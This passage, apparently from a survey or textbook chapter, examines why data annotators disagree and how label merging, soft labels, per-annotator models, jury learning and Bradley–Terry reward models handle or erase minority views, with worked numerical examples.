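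This does not mean that three quarters of the disagreement was error. Even a careful annotator may be unable to tell whether "Oh, that's just perfect", an example from Chew and colleagues, is sarcastic, and may label it differently each time. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate such cases by measuring how often annotators disagreed with each other and with themselves. If annotators disagree only with each other, the item should be subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, it should be ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled. To test this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their categories had no significant relationship with the agreement scores, and the two researchers often disagreed on the categories, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. Repeated ratings can therefore show how much of the disagreement is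 stable, but not what causes it.

Preferences between chatbot answers are no steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The 59% comes from only 29 comparisons, too few to distinguish it from the 50% expected by chance. Because the questions were their own, changing guesses about what someone else wanted to know can't explain the inconsistency.

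### Reasons in the annotators' own words

The most direct way to learn why annotators disagree is to ask them. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labeled 500 items and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations for each item, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if no annotator who had given it still thought their own explanation made sense.

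In one item, annotators read that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each and judged whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. Two answered "neither", one said that it follows and one said that it contradicts the text. On review, the last two each rejected their own explanation, which left only "neither", although the stored labels suggest a contested item.

Annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations across the dataset. Of the 878 different labels given to items, 129 (about one in seven) lost the support of everyone who had given them. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Much of the disagreement therefore remained, even though annotators had a chance to withdraw their labels.

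A weakness of the method is that annotators reread their own reasons beside everyone else's, so someone who withdrew a label may have noticed a slip or may have been persuaded by a colleague. In the preprint example, two of the other three annotators still accepted the reason for "contradicts" after the annotator who wrote it had withdrawn it. A developer could avoid this problem by having annotators check their own reasons before they see anyone else's.

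Experts' guesses about why annotators disagree are a poor substitute for the annotators' own reasons. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators' written explanations differed considerably from linguists' earlier account of why people disagree on the same kind of task. In about 13% of the data, annotators chose the same label for different reasons, so people who agree on a label may still have read the text differently.

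Chew and colleagues reanalyzed the VariErr judgements and found that some pairs of annotators were consistently more likely to accept each other's reasoning. They call this "evidence toward, not a proof of" real differences in interpretation. Two annotators might also agree because they use the same bad shortcut, such as counting shared words, or because they are the only two with relevant expertise. With just four annotators, the analysis could not distinguish these explanations.

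### Why people prefer different chatbot answers

The best evidence on preference data comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been released only with merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so its users could not study them.

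Zhang and colleagues counted preferences as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, but set aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. Even so, preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
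| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
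| What the model says it is able to do | 4% | 4% |

The percentages in each column add up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. The percentages depend on the prompts too. MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic collected to test harmlessness, which probably explains why its annotators disagreed over refusals so much more often.

A task is underspecified when people can reasonably interpret it in different ways. When two chatbots were asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one described itself as a robust database and the other displayed a command prompt. Annotators who disagree about these answers may have the same tastes and differ only about what the user wanted. A chatbot could resolve this by asking the user what they meant. Disagreements about length, by contrast, may continue even after everyone understands the request.

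Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The table only partly supports this. Its "errors" are the chatbot's, such as invented facts, and it has no category for an annotator who misread an answer or clicked on the wrong one. The 14% and 24% therefore do not measure how often annotators made mistakes. They also do not measure legitimate disagreement about the chatbot's errors, since one annotator may have noticed a false statement and forgiven it while another missed it.

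Three of the researchers assigned the causes, rather than the annotators themselves. When the three independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. That is respectable for a task with ten overlapping categories, but it only shows that the researchers tended to see the same differences between the answers. One answer may be seven times as long as the other, for example, but the annotators may have disagreed for another reason. Neither analysis used repeated ratings, so it is also unclear how many annotators would have made the same choice a few days later.

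The study shows that people had plausible grounds to disagree about most of these pairs, so it is unsafe to treat every minority vote as noise. Whether a particular vote is legitimate still depends on the annotator's role.

### Ties and several acceptable answers

A form that requires one choice records a preference even when an annotator likes both answers or neither. Allowing ties and multiple answers helps a developer tell whether individual annotators are undecided or disagree with each other. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for an item but chose only one in 83% of their responses. They usually had a clear view, and the variation came largely from differences between annotators.

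The figure may be slightly too high, because people tend to tick the first plausible option and neglect the rest. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites survey research on this habit and recommends asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. In *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024), annotators judged how two sentences were connected, either by supplying their own linking word or by choosing from a fixed list. The fixed list produced more disagreement and a wider range of answers, and half of its categories never appeared among the merged labels from the free version. Some apparent differences between annotators may therefore also come from the design of the task.

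In *Hidden Consensus*, a study in Malaysia, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of chatbot answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three of the 20 participants saw each prompt. They marked each of three answers as acceptable or not and gave a short reason for each mark. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. A developer who kept only the most widely accepted answer to one of these prompts would have discarded another that most of the participants also accepted.

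One prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted an answer that gave practical workplace advice, and two also accepted one that discussed the tension between national identity and business custom. A forced choice would have recorded the practical answer as the winner and the other as a loser.

The 79% is less striking than it seems because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If participants had accepted each answer with 65% probability, regardless of its content, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure shows that people often found several answers acceptable, but not that they agreed about which ones. The written reasons are better evidence of that, but Chua and colleagues present only a few examples.

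The design may also have encouraged acceptance. The three small commercial language models that wrote the answers were supposed to agree, disagree and take a balanced position, but on sensitive prompts they sometimes all gave cautious answers, which are easy to accept together. The instructions also told participants that there was no single correct answer. Chua and colleagues, however, think 79% is probably an underestimate, because they assigned prompts at random and some participants may have lacked the background to appreciate an answer. The study had 20 participants and three votes per prompt, so it cannot determine which effect was larger, and Chua and colleagues do not present the figure as an estimate for Malaysia.

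Discarding an acceptable answer can be harmless, because a chatbot usually has to give one answer and users who would have accepted another may be satisfied with it. It does harm when developers treat the discarded answer as a bad one in training, or when the same group's favored answer is discarded every time. Ordinary agreement measures don't help find these cases, since most assume one label per annotator. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) offers a measure for annotators who accept several answers.

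### A minimum record for each label

A developer who wants to interpret disagreement later should store at least the following:

| What to store | What it helps to find out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item, question, instructions and options | Whether annotators were answering the same question | Almost none |
| A lasting code for the annotator | Who is generally strict, and whether the same people always dissent | Some risk to privacy |
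| The original answer, including ties, multiple choices and "don't know" | Whether a person was undecided or the group was divided | Slightly longer forms |
| The date and the time taken | Whether haste or tiredness played a part | Almost none |
| A second rating, for a sample of items | How much of the disagreement is stable | Extra labels and a delay |
| A written reason, for a sample of items | Whether a dissenter misread the item or holds a different view | Several minutes per item |

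A few items with obvious answers can catch annotators who aren't paying attention. Fleisig and colleagues recommend this check because it doesn't penalize annotators for disagreeing on other items. The developer has to choose the items carefully. The researchers who let annotators pick several NLI labels had planned to use 12 items that were labeled unanimously in an earlier dataset, but their new annotators disagreed about those too.

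Repeat labels and written reasons add a moderate cost if the developer collects them only for samples of the comments. Suppose ten people each label 1,000 comments, at 30 seconds a comment and $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The basic labels cost about $1,170, and repeating a tenth of them adds $117. Written reasons take longer. The VariErr annotators needed about three minutes per item in the first round, and at that pace, reasons from all ten people on 50 comments would add about $360. The developer should choose those comments at random before labeling starts, so that people can write their reasons as they label. A reason written weeks later may not be the one that led to the label.

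Collecting annotators' codes, backgrounds and written reasons costs money, and together these details may identify someone, especially a member of a small community. Fleisig and colleagues warn against repeatedly asking minority groups to explain what offends them if the resulting system serves them no better. In most projects, developers can limit both problems by asking only background questions relevant to the task and storing the answers separately from the labels.

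## Merging labels into one or training on all of them

A developer who has recorded which annotator gave each label can merge the labels more carefully than by majority vote, or train a model on all of them. Careful merging uses these records to estimate how reliable each annotator is, while methods that preserve disagreement use them to learn how each annotator answers.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

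A majority vote counts every annotator equally, which wastes information if some are much more accurate than others. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. Asked whether a comment is toxic, the accurate annotator says yes and the other two say no. If toxic and harmless comments are equally common, and the annotators make their mistakes independently, the developer can work out how likely these answers are in each case:

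if the comment is toxic: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

if it is not toxic: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

probability that it is toxic = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

So the comment is probably toxic, although most of the annotators said it wasn't. That probability also depends on how common toxic comments are. If only 8% of comments are toxic, as in the Civil Comments data, the same three answers give a 26% probability that this one is toxic.

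Developers rarely know in advance how accurate their annotators are. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the accuracies and the true labels together. They wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), which calls the method a "workhorse for crowdsourcing". It alternates between two estimates, as *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) sets out:

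1. Guess the true labels, for example from the share of votes. A comment that two of three annotators call toxic starts with a 67% chance of being toxic.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate each annotator's error rates, along with the overall share of toxic comments.
3. Use the new rates to recalculate the probability that each comment is toxic, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, then give each comment its most probable label.

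Each annotator's error rates form a table called a confusion matrix. It records how often the annotator says "toxic" when a comment is toxic and how often when it isn't, so the algorithm can distinguish a strict annotator from a careless one. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) counts K × (K − 1) unknown rates per annotator for K labels, so a yes-or-no question has 2 and a five-point scale has 20. Someone who has rated only 20 comments has provided too little information to estimate 20 rates. The basic model also ignores that some items are harder to label than others.

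### How a consistent minority comes to look unreliable

The algorithm has no correct answers to check against, so it can estimate an annotator's accuracy only from how well their labels fit with other people's. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two assumptions that make this reasonable: annotators behave the same way on every item, and their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) compares annotators to a network of sensors observing the same event and reporting to a centre. This comparison suits radiologists looking for a fracture better than people judging whether a comment is insulting.

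Suppose annotators A, B and C label 100 comments. All three call 10 of them toxic and 60 harmless. The other 30 contain a slur that members of the targeted group use among themselves. A and B call these toxic, while C, who belongs to the group, calls them harmless. The algorithm starts by giving each of the 30 comments a 67% chance of being toxic, which rises to 93% after one round, 99.8% after two, and soon practically 100%. It finally estimates that C detects only a quarter of toxic comments.

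C's labels contain no careless errors, because C applied one rule throughout. Having the same three people label more comments would only make the estimate of C's supposed error rate more precise. If the developer had recruited four annotators who shared C's view and two who shared A and B's, the algorithm would have labeled all 30 comments "harmless" and estimated that A and B wrongly flag a third of harmless comments.

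Whether this is a fault depends on the annotators' role. If they are applying a company rule that bans the slur in all contexts, the algorithm is right to discount C's labels. If their labels are supposed to record what a community thinks, the algorithm has misrepresented a two-to-one split as near certainty. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) object to such methods in *Dealing with Disagreements* because these account for systematic differences between annotators only to arrive at a single label, which hides how much people disagreed.

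### Training on soft labels

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on the soft label. The usual loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is cross-entropy:

loss = − Σ (share of annotators who chose label k) × ln(probability that the model gives to label k)

Consider again the comment that seven of ten annotators call toxic:

| Model's probability of "toxic" | Loss against the merged label | Loss against the soft label |
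|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The loss on the merged label keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that label. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 70%, and a near-certain prediction gives a higher loss than a prediction of 50%. Putting ten copies of the comment in the training set, as Basile and colleagues suggest, has the same effect, because the losses on the copies add up to ten times the soft-label loss.

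Training on soft labels instead of merged ones makes more difference when each item has many annotators. Suppose a dataset contains many similar comments, each of which 70% of people would call toxic. With three annotators per comment, the majority will say "toxic" on about 78% of them, so a model trained on merged labels will learn a probability near 78% instead of 70%. With 25 annotators per comment, the majority will say "toxic" on about 98%, so the merged labels will badly overstate the agreement.

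A soft label does not record who dissented, so a developer who learns that 40% of annotators would object to a comment may still need to know whether those annotators are the people the comment targets.

### One output per annotator

Merged labels can also be inconsistent from one item to the next. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe two posts that contain the same phrase. One goes to annotators who mostly find the phrase offensive and the other to annotators who mostly don't, so the posts get opposite labels. A model trained on the merged labels then has to learn from contradictory examples, even though each annotator may have been consistent.

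They predict each annotator's labels separately. They used BERT, an older language model from Google, to turn each post into a list of 768 numbers. In their main design, all the annotators share this part of the model, and each has a small output layer that turns the numbers into that person's predicted answer. If three of 18 annotators labeled a post, the loss is the sum of the errors on only those three answers. The shared part still learns from every label in the dataset.

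For a new post, the model predicts the answers of all 18 annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took the majority vote of these predictions and scored it against the annotators' original majority label. Their models did as well as or better than models trained on merged labels on seven yes-or-no tasks, which were detecting hate speech in posts from the social network Gab and detecting each of six emotions in Reddit posts. The spread of the predicted votes also predicted actual disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty, so a moderator could use it to choose which posts to review by hand.

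These datasets suited the method. The 18 annotators of the Gab posts, for example, had labeled an average of about 4,800 posts each. Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, adapted the design for an earlier round of the public competition on learning from disagreement. On all four datasets, it predicted soft labels worse than a plain model with one output. One dataset was a poor fit for the design, because more than 800 people had taken part and each tweet had only five labels. Another should have suited it well, because the same three annotators, who described themselves as a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man, had labeled all of its Arabic tweets for sexism. The model with an output for each annotator still did worse, with a cross-entropy of 1.89 against 1.77 for the plain model. Vitsakis and colleagues suspect that 657 training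 tweets were too few.

They defend the method by arguing that the competition rewarded predicting the amount of disagreement, whereas they aimed to represent the people who disagree, so that developers can amplify minority views. This defence is only partly convincing. A model that predicted all three annotators correctly would also have predicted the soft label correctly, so the poor score means that some of the method's individual predictions were wrong. If a developer used those wrong predictions to amplify minority views, the result would amplify the model's errors.

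### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) addressed the problem of annotators who have labeled very little. Its data consisted of about 108,000 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280 annotators. Most annotators had rated only about 20 comments. The model borrows from recommender systems, which predict how a viewer will rate a film. It combines what it has learned about the text, the annotator and the annotator's groups, so it can rely on the groups when it has little information about the person.

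The developer then specifies a jury, say six women and six men, with four of the twelve seats for Black jurors. The software draws twelve matching annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's rating of a new comment and averages the ratings. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the averages, so a few badly predicted jurors have little influence. Repeating the draw doesn't help if the predictions for most jurors are wrong in the same direction. The developer can use different juries for comments on different subjects, or ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

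Gordon and colleagues compared the predictions with annotators' actual ratings of comments that the model had not seen. The merged-label model makes one prediction per comment for everybody:

| Annotators | Average error, merged-label model | Average error, jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that any model given the annotator's identity should beat one without it. The more important result is that the gap between groups nearly disappeared. A version given only annotators' groups had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounts for less than a third of the improvement. Most of the improvement came from learning how individuals differ from others in their group.

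Jury learning also predicted the average rating of ten annotators better than the merged-label model, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41, even though predicting an average is the merged-label model's own task. But an average of only ten ratings depends heavily on who the ten people are, and only jury learning had information about them. The result doesn't show that jury learning would better predict the average opinion of the public.

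Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to each design a jury, and could analyze 16 of the designs. The share of non-White people on these juries was 2.9 times their share among the annotators in the training data, and using the juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of annotators therefore affects what a toxicity filter removes. The experiment didn't address whether the changed decisions were better. A predicted vote also carries less authority than a real one, because the annotators rated other comments, not the one being classified.

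### Grouping annotators who agree

Jury learning requires information about annotators' backgrounds, but Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proposed a method that needs only their ID codes. It measures how well each pair of annotators agrees on the items that both labeled, using Cohen's kappa where each item has one label, and groups annotators with similar patterns into clusters. The developer then takes the majority label for each item within each cluster and trains a model with one output per cluster. Pooling annotators this way gives each output more training data, which helps when a few annotators supplied most of the labels. In a set of tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, for example, one of the eleven annotators had supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676.

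Belay and colleagues studied 40 datasets of sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages, but only 15 had enough annotators to make clustering them worthwhile. The version of the model with a separate output layer for each cluster beat training on merged labels in all 15 datasets, and beat the corresponding model with one layer per annotator in 11.

Some of clustering's largest gains over merged labels are misleading. On the Nigerian Pidgin tweets, clustering had a macro-F1 (a score out of 100 that gives every category equal weight) of 62.5, while merged labels had 23.5. About 55% of those tweets are negative, so a model that always answered "negative" would score about 24. The merged-label scores for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also match what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. In these three cases the merged-label model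 probably failed to learn the task, which may have more to do with the training settings than with merging. Where it did learn, clustering's advantage was often small. On Igbo hate speech, for example, clustering scored 84.0 and merged labels 83.7.

Clustering also preserves only some of the disagreement among annotators. Belay and colleagues set the number of clusters to the smallest number of labels on any item, usually three, regardless of how many distinct views the annotators held. They then took a majority vote of the clusters and scored it against the majority label. Their results are evidence that separate labels can help a model predict the majority label, which is useful even to a developer who believes each item has one correct label. Basile and colleagues cite similar findings in medical imaging, where models that learned both the consensus and the individual doctors' labels predicted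 more accurately.

### How the 2025 competition scored models

Perspectivists who want more than a better prediction of the majority vote need a test other than agreement with merged labels. Gordon and colleagues report an earlier finding that a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 against merged labels, but only 0.73 when the scoring properly counted the answers of people outside the majority. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

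In the 2025 competition, Leonardelli and colleagues scored models on soft labels and on individual annotators' answers. Earlier rounds had used cross-entropy for soft labels, but the organizers dropped it after research showed that it behaves oddly as a score. For example, in the table of losses above, a perfect prediction of a 70–30 split has a loss of 0.61, while a perfect prediction of a unanimous item has a loss of 0, so contested datasets make every model look worse. The distance between the predicted and actual soft labels, by contrast, is 0 for any perfect prediction.

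For rating scales, the organizers used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the ratings are. If all annotators gave a 4, a model that predicts a unanimous 5 is off by 1, and one that predicts a unanimous −5 is off by 9. For individual annotators' ratings, they replaced the share of wrong answers with the average distance as a fraction of the scale. The best results for individuals were:

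| Task | Annotators in the dataset | Measure | Best system | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | Share wrong | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | Distance | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Similar questions | 4 | Distance | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | Share wrong | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Models predicted individuals' labels well when the same four people had labeled nearly everything. These annotators had also explained their labels in writing, and the leading systems used these explanations. On the irony task, the average annotator had labeled about 1% of the items. Only the winning team did significantly better there than predicting the most common answer for everyone, and it still got 29% of answers wrong.

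The top two teams in the overall ranking both gave large language models examples of how an annotator had labeled other items. The second-place team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), predicted each annotator's answers this way and then combined the predictions into a soft label (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). The top three teams all derived their soft labels from individual predictions, so modeling individuals did not worsen predictions of the overall split. This conflicts with the 2023 result of Vitsakis and colleagues, though the models and data were different.

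The winning team found that examples of an annotator's past labels brought large gains and demographic information almost none. Another team, which trained a smaller model, did benefit from annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition provides no evidence about people who never labeled anything, who make up nearly all the users of a deployed system.

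### Confident errors about hate speech

Models trained on merged labels may be most dangerous when they are wrong about contested items and give no warning. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, June 2026) looked for this in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts in which three annotators marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on about half of the posts. In 42.6% of the contested test posts, they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues see this boundary as the main source of disagreement, although in the other 57.4% at least one annotator marked the post as normal.

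They trained three versions of BERT, on majority labels, on soft labels and with one output for each of 106 annotators. Accuracy here apparently means agreement with the majority label, and confidence is the probability that the model gives to its own answer:

| Trained on | Accuracy, settled posts | Accuracy, contested posts | Confidence when wrong at the hate/offensive boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
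| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80% | 58% | 0.65 |
| Each annotator's labels | 83% | 55% | 0.50 |

All three models had an overall accuracy of about 69%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would see no difference. But the model trained on majority labels was much more confident in its mistakes at the boundary. A moderation system that automatically removes posts above a certain confidence would act on more of these mistakes.

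Muhumuza and colleagues also conclude that none of the training methods "recover" accuracy on contested posts, and that developers must instead change how they collect labels. The first part of this argument is weak, because the majority label is unstable on these posts. Suppose 60% of people would call a post offensive and 40% would call it hate speech. When three annotators split two to one on such a post, the majority will choose "offensive" 60% of the time. Even a model that estimates these percentages exactly can therefore match the majority on only 60% of such posts, which is close to what the models achieved. The low accuracy mostly results from scoring contested posts against one label.

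The difference in confidence is better evidence against merging, though it has limits. The comparison covers only the posts that a model got wrong, so the version with one output per annotator may simply be less confident about everything. That version also averages the probabilities from all 106 outputs, which tends to produce moderate values and, as Muhumuza and colleagues point out, can hide minority views that individual outputs had learned. On contested posts labeled "offensive", it was only 25% accurate, against 45% for the model trained on majority labels.

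To test whether annotators disagreed simply because some had misread the posts, researchers compared the words that annotators had highlighted as reasons for their labels. Annotators who chose different labels highlighted much the same words as those who chose the same label, so they had probably noticed the same things and judged them differently. Some of the disagreements may still be careless mistakes, because each post had only three annotators and none of them labeled the same post twice.

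### Predicting the people who disagree most

Perspectivist methods should be most valuable to annotators whose views a majority vote would discard. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. Five were versions of the design with one output per annotator, and three were simple averages for comparison. Others came from recommender systems or from methods for filling gaps in tables.

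For each annotator, they calculated how often other people who labeled the same texts gave a different answer. They compared this disagreement with the algorithms' error, measured as the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, divided by the square of the scale's range. Within a dataset, the error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). For comparison, always predicting the midpoint on a yes-or-no question gives an error of 0.25. The result held when they left out any one family of algorithms, including the simple averages.

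The number of texts an annotator had labeled made no significant difference to the error. The error was 0.001 higher for each standard deviation decrease in that number (confidence interval −0.001 to 0.003). The interval is narrow, so any average effect across these algorithms is probably small.

These results are evidence that perspectivist methods fall short of their own goal of learning each person's view. If a model predicts the average answer, its error will always be larger for people far from the average. When 70% of people say yes and the model predicts 0.7, the squared error is 0.09 for those who say yes and 0.49 for those who say no. A model that had learned each person's view would predict a consistent dissenter's answers as well as anyone else's. The remaining gap in error suggests that the algorithms still pull their predictions for dissenters towards the majority view, even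 though they train on everybody's labels. Collecting more labels from the same people, the usual remedy, doesn't appear to close the gap.

A defender can reply that some dissenters are unpredictable. Someone who clicks at random will often disagree with others, and no model can get that person's expected error on a yes-or-no question below 0.25. The datasets seldom include repeated labels, so Lowmanstone and colleagues could not separate careless annotators from people with stable but unusual views. In the earlier experiment, annotators repeated their own answers only 74% of the time, which suggests that inconsistency could explain a good part of the gap.

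A stronger reply is that the study makes the wrong comparison for choosing between the two practices. It shows that dissenters are harder to predict than conformists, but a developer needs to know whether a model predicts dissenters more accurately when trained on separate labels than on merged ones. In the jury learning experiment it apparently did, at least at the group level. Black annotators had the largest error under the merged-label model, and their error fell by 0.47 points with separate labels, compared with 0.21 for Asian annotators.

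The finding about the number of labels is also less discouraging than it seems. Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people who had labeled more with people who had labeled less, and did not test the effect of removing labels. The two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, those who label the most may also work the fastest. A model may also learn most of what it can about someone from a few examples, which would fit with the large gains that the competition's winners got from annotators' past labels. The study did not include the prompting methods that won the competition. In preliminary trials, the researchers had found language models too expensive and no better than the other algorithms.

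They suggest that dataset creators who want better predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. This advice suits prescriptive annotation, but in descriptive annotation such guidelines would make annotators easier to predict by telling them not to express their own views.

A developer can test whether training on separate labels helps dissenters. The annotators who disagree most with the others label some of the test items twice, and the developer excludes those who often contradict themselves. The developer then trains one model on merged labels and another on separate labels, and compares how well they predict the remaining dissenters' labels. If the model trained on separate labels does no better, it isn't representing the dissenters' views, whatever its average score.

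## What a single reward score does to divided preferences

A standard reward model gives each chatbot answer a single score, so fitting the scores merges annotators' preferences even when the developer keeps every preference in the training data.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers usually use to fit the scores, rests on a simple picture of how people choose. Every answer has a true score, annotators perceive each score with some random error, and they pick whichever answer seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability that an annotator chooses answer A over answer B is

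P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Annotators choose A 50% of the time if the gap is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 95% if it is 3.

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole set of independent choices is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimize:

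loss = Σ ln(1 + e^−(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer))

The sum runs over all the comparisons. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the reward model is often a language model with an extra output layer that produces the score, so one set of parameters has to fit every comparison in the dataset.

Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B, and 60 of them prefer A. As with soft labels, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the actual split, which here requires a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

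If the developer instead takes a majority vote first and records all 100 comparisons as wins for A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. Developers can stop the scores from growing without limit by using regularization, which adds a penalty for large scores. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores, the gap settles at about 2.1, and the model predicts that 89% of people prefer A. With a penalty a tenth as large, the gap is 3.9 and the prediction is 98%. The result would be the same if 51 or 99 annotators had preferred A, because the gap depends only on the penalty the developer chooses. In a real reward model, the other comparisons also limit the gap, but they don't restore the 40 votes that the majority vote discarded. Even so, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats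 training as a form of voting, reports that many prominent systems merge preferences this way.

Keeping all the labels may only postpone the loss of the minority's view until the developer trains the language model on the scores. Under ideal conditions, as Halpern and colleagues set out, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(s × score)

where s measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the language model was equally likely to give A and B at the start, and the gap is 0.41, then s = 1 produces A 60% of the time, the same as the share of annotators who prefer it. With s = 5 the figure is 88%, and with s = 10 it is 98%. A developer who trained the reward model on all 100 labels can still end up with a chatbot that almost always gives the majority's answer.

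Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO replaces the explicit score with an implicit one and has no theory of whose preferences count.

### Division and indifference look the same

A reward gap of 0.41 between answers A and B fits at least two different populations. In one, 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. In the other, everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60% of the time. The reward model learns the same two scores from both, but a chatbot that always gives answer A would disappoint 40% of the first population and hardly bother anyone in the second.

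Asking people twice would distinguish the two cases. Members of the divided population would always repeat their choice, while members of the nearly indifferent one would do so only 52% of the time. In the experiment with ChatGPT histories, people repeated 68% of their choices, so real data probably contain both division and indifference. But the standard loss can't use this information, because it represents each comparison only as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, without identifying who made it.

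*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that developers cannot identify hidden types of annotator from choices between two answers, however many they collect, and need rankings of three or more answers instead.

### Why training works like a Borda count

The scores become harder to interpret when there are more than two answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when annotators' choices depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as their income or values. They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

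The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. At the lowest possible loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. This means each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual averages.

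Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A then beats each of its rivals by 60% to 40%. Yet the Borda counts are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, because B gets 40% against A and 100% against C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these preferences gives B a score 0.31 above A's and 1.55 above C's:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
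|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

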